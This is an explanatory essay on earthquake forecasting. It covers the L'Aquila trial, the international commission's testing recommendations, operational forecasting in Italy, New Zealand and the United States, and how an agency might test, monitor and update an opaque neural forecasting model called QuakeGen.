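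The predictions caused widespread alarm, and on 31 March the Civil Protection Department convened Italy's Major Risks Commission. The experts concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small earthquakes "a sure precursor of a strong event". Science Chronicle (2016) contrasts their caution with the openly reassuring message that the public received from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head. DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial* gives the message as "no danger", because the small shocks were relieving the pressure. This was bad seismology, because small earthquakes raise the chance of a larger one, and it would take roughly 2,000 earthquakes like the largest of the series, a magnitude 4.1, to release the energy of one magnitude 6.3. Rosen (2014) reports that a wiretap later implicated the department's director, Guido Bertolaso, in spreading the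 idea and in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public.

The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but the judge, Marco Billi, said he had convicted the seven for failing to analyze the threat properly, not for failing to predict it. Relatives of the victims argued that the reassurance had kept people indoors, and IFLScience reports that the court found evidence that some victims had planned to leave but changed their minds.

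An appeal court cleared the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015).

The estimate given earlier put the chance of a large earthquake in those days at around 1 in 1,000. The cost-loss rule would hardly have supported evacuating the city, but it would have supported telling people that the risk had risen. For someone who could spend a few nights with relatives in a safer house, leaving would have been little trouble and might have been reasonable. Telling people there was "no danger" replaced a small probability with zero and so took that choice away from them. Giuliani's alarms had the opposite fault, because they implied a high probability without a record of successful forecasts to support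 it.

### What the international commission required

The Italian government set up ICEF two weeks after the earthquake. It made these recommendations about forecasting methods and their use:

- Test every method intended for official use on both past and future earthquakes, and keep testing it prospectively for as long as it is in use.
- Require it to be reliable and to show skill relative to an established reference, such as the official long-term forecast.
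- Appoint an independent panel to evaluate methods, interpret their output and assess unofficial predictions like Giuliani's.
- Decide before a crisis which probabilities will lead to which actions, using an analysis of costs and benefits where possible.
- Publish probabilities all the time, so that people get used to them while the risk is low.

A new procedure should pass through three phases. Researchers first build the models and then compare them in a testbed. Finally, the authorities check whether the forecasts are useful for decisions, and they set the thresholds. The commission did not require anyone to explain how a model reaches its forecasts, so an opaque model could in principle pass all three phases.

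Peresan (2012), in *Operational earthquake forecast/prediction*, adds that the authorities should consider the whole range of possible measures when judging a method, from better preparedness to evacuation. A forecast too vague to justify an evacuation may still justify checking emergency supplies.

### How three countries issue forecasts

In operational earthquake forecasting, an official body regularly updates earthquake probabilities and gives them to decision-makers. The table summarizes Mizrahi and colleagues' descriptions of it in three countries.

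| | Italy | New Zealand | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | The next week, every midnight and after each earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more | One day to 100 years, with updates as a sequence develops | A day, week, month and year after a mainshock |
| Method | Weighted average of three clustering models | Combination of short-, medium- and long-term models | Reasenberg–Jones for most domestic earthquakes, ETAS for foreign ones |
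| Audience | Officials | Officials and the public | Officials and the public |
| Testing of the models | Entry in a CSEP experiment is compulsory | CSEP tested many of the models, and experts chose the combination | Limited for Reasenberg–Jones, more for ETAS |
| Testing of the issued forecasts | Systematic | Not systematic | Not systematic for domestic forecasts |

Of the three, only Italy makes an independent test a condition of use, and it also follows up after adoption. Spassiani and colleagues, some of whom developed the system's models, checked its forecasts against 172 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more from January 2013 to May 2020. The forecasts were well calibrated except during the destructive sequence that began near Amatrice in August 2016, when they were too low. One reason is that the system relies on data about the latest small earthquakes, and the catalog misses many of them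 just after a large one. Leaving out the day after each of the six strongest shocks removed much of the shortfall in the total, but the forecast and observed frequencies agreed well only when the team left out the whole sequence. An average over the seven years would have hidden the fact that the system was least reliable when officials most needed it.

Italy has not followed the commission's advice to publish the forecasts. Mizrahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the L'Aquila trial, after which seismologists and officials wanted legal protection before making public statements about risk.

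New Zealand's forecasts are much more open. Two weeks after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of November 2016, a public forecast put the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.0 to 6.9 in the next week at 41%. These public forecasts are hard to test because they overlap and cover different periods, and few earthquakes reach their usual threshold of magnitude 5.

The USGS now posts forecasts after earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the contiguous United States and 5 or more in other states and territories, according to its website. Mizrahi and colleagues thought the agency unlikely to test its Reasenberg–Jones forecasts comprehensively, because their main weakness is already known. The model leaves out aftershocks of aftershocks, so its ranges for the number of aftershocks are unreliable. ETAS, which includes them, performed well for three years after the 2020 Puerto Rico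 earthquake. *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* (2025) proposes a more systematic evaluation that measures error, precision and bias.

If the agency demands a full prospective test of QuakeGen, it will be stricter with the network than the USGS has been with Reasenberg–Jones. The stricter standard is partly justified, because seismologists can explain where Reasenberg–Jones goes wrong but depend much more on the test for QuakeGen. But the agency should put its existing model through the same test. Otherwise it might keep a worse model simply because it already uses it.

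### Monitoring after adoption

Once QuakeGen is in use, the agency should keep running ETAS on the same earthquakes. If both models do badly in one month, the earthquakes were probably unusual. If only QuakeGen does badly, the network or its inputs may have a fault.

Frequent checks will produce false alarms. Suppose the agency tests each month's forecasts separately at the 5% level. Even if nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

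$$1-0.95^{12}\approx0.46$$

Testing at the 0.4% level reduces this to about 5%, but a single month will then reveal only large faults. The agency should also check the total for the past year, which can reveal smaller ones.

These checks work only after earthquakes have happened, so they may come too late for a rare large one. An alarm that checks the inputs works immediately. In Alim's second test, comparing the inputs with the training range would have given a warning before the linear model issued its absurd forecasts. The alarm should also compare each new sequence with the most similar ones in the training data, because a combination of inputs can be unusual even if each number is within its range, such as a very large mainshock with almost no early aftershocks.

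An alarm of this kind will tend to go off after the largest earthquakes, when people most want a forecast, so the agency needs a fallback that is ready to publish. ETAS may be too slow, since it can take hours. The agency could first publish a Reasenberg–Jones forecast, which takes almost no time to calculate, and replace it when ETAS finishes. BGS found that its AI models forecast the next 24 hours of aftershocks about as well as ETAS, but in seconds. This suggests that the agency could let a fast network that merely matches ETAS cover just the hours before the ETAS forecast is ready.

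People may also change a forecast before publishing it. USGS analysts can adjust the model's parameters with software that Barall (2026) describes in *New Analyst GUI For Operational Aftershock Forecasting*. Italian seismologists correct their forecasts by hand in the first hours after a large earthquake. The agency should store both the original forecast and the published one. Otherwise it can't tell whether a good record is due to the network or to the people correcting it.

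### Whether an update inherits the record

Suppose Zhu offers a new version of QuakeGen a year after the agency adopts the old one. If the new version has to start with no record, the agency will use an outdated model for two more years while it waits for another 80 mainshocks. Developers might also stop fixing small errors, because every correction would void their approval. Most updates change little, so the old version's success is surely some evidence about the new one.

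The argument against letting an updated model inherit its predecessor's test result is that a small change can greatly alter the forecasts, and nobody can work out how by reading an opaque model's code. Even sensible updates to transparent models can fail. During the Italian earthquake sequences of 2009 and 2012, the system's developers tried refitting their models every day, and the refitted models forecast too many earthquakes late in each sequence. Spassiani and colleagues think the large amount of earlier data held the parameters steady while the real activity died away faster.

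Comparing the forecasts themselves can settle some cases. The agency can run both versions on every input from the test. If no cell's forecast differs by more than 2%, the new version's log-likelihood per earthquake can be lower than the old one's by at most

$$\ln1.02+0.02\,\frac{\Lambda}{N}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the total number of earthquakes that the old version forecast and $N$ is the number that occurred. With QuakeGen's excess of 30%, $\Lambda/N$ is 1.3 and the limit is about 0.046. If the old version had a gain of 0.2 over ETAS, the new one would have gained at least 0.15 on the same earthquakes. It could reasonably inherit the record, although the two versions might still disagree about an earthquake unlike any in the test.

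If the forecasts differ more than that, the old record justifies testing the new version but not publishing its forecasts. The agency can run the new version alongside the old one, without publishing its forecasts, until enough earthquakes have occurred to test it. This doesn't apply if the original test included an automatic retraining rule, because the record then covers each network retrained under that rule.

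A model's test record can also stop applying even if the model hasn't been updated. In 2012 New Zealand's earthquake agency changed how it located earthquakes and measured their magnitudes, and its catalog then showed far fewer earthquakes between magnitudes 3 and 5. The parameters of the country's ETAS model predated the change, so seismologists halved its background rate to compensate. They could do this because they knew which number in the formula was the background rate. QuakeGen has no such number, so after a change like this the agency should return to its fallback until Zhu has retrained the network and the new version has passed a test.
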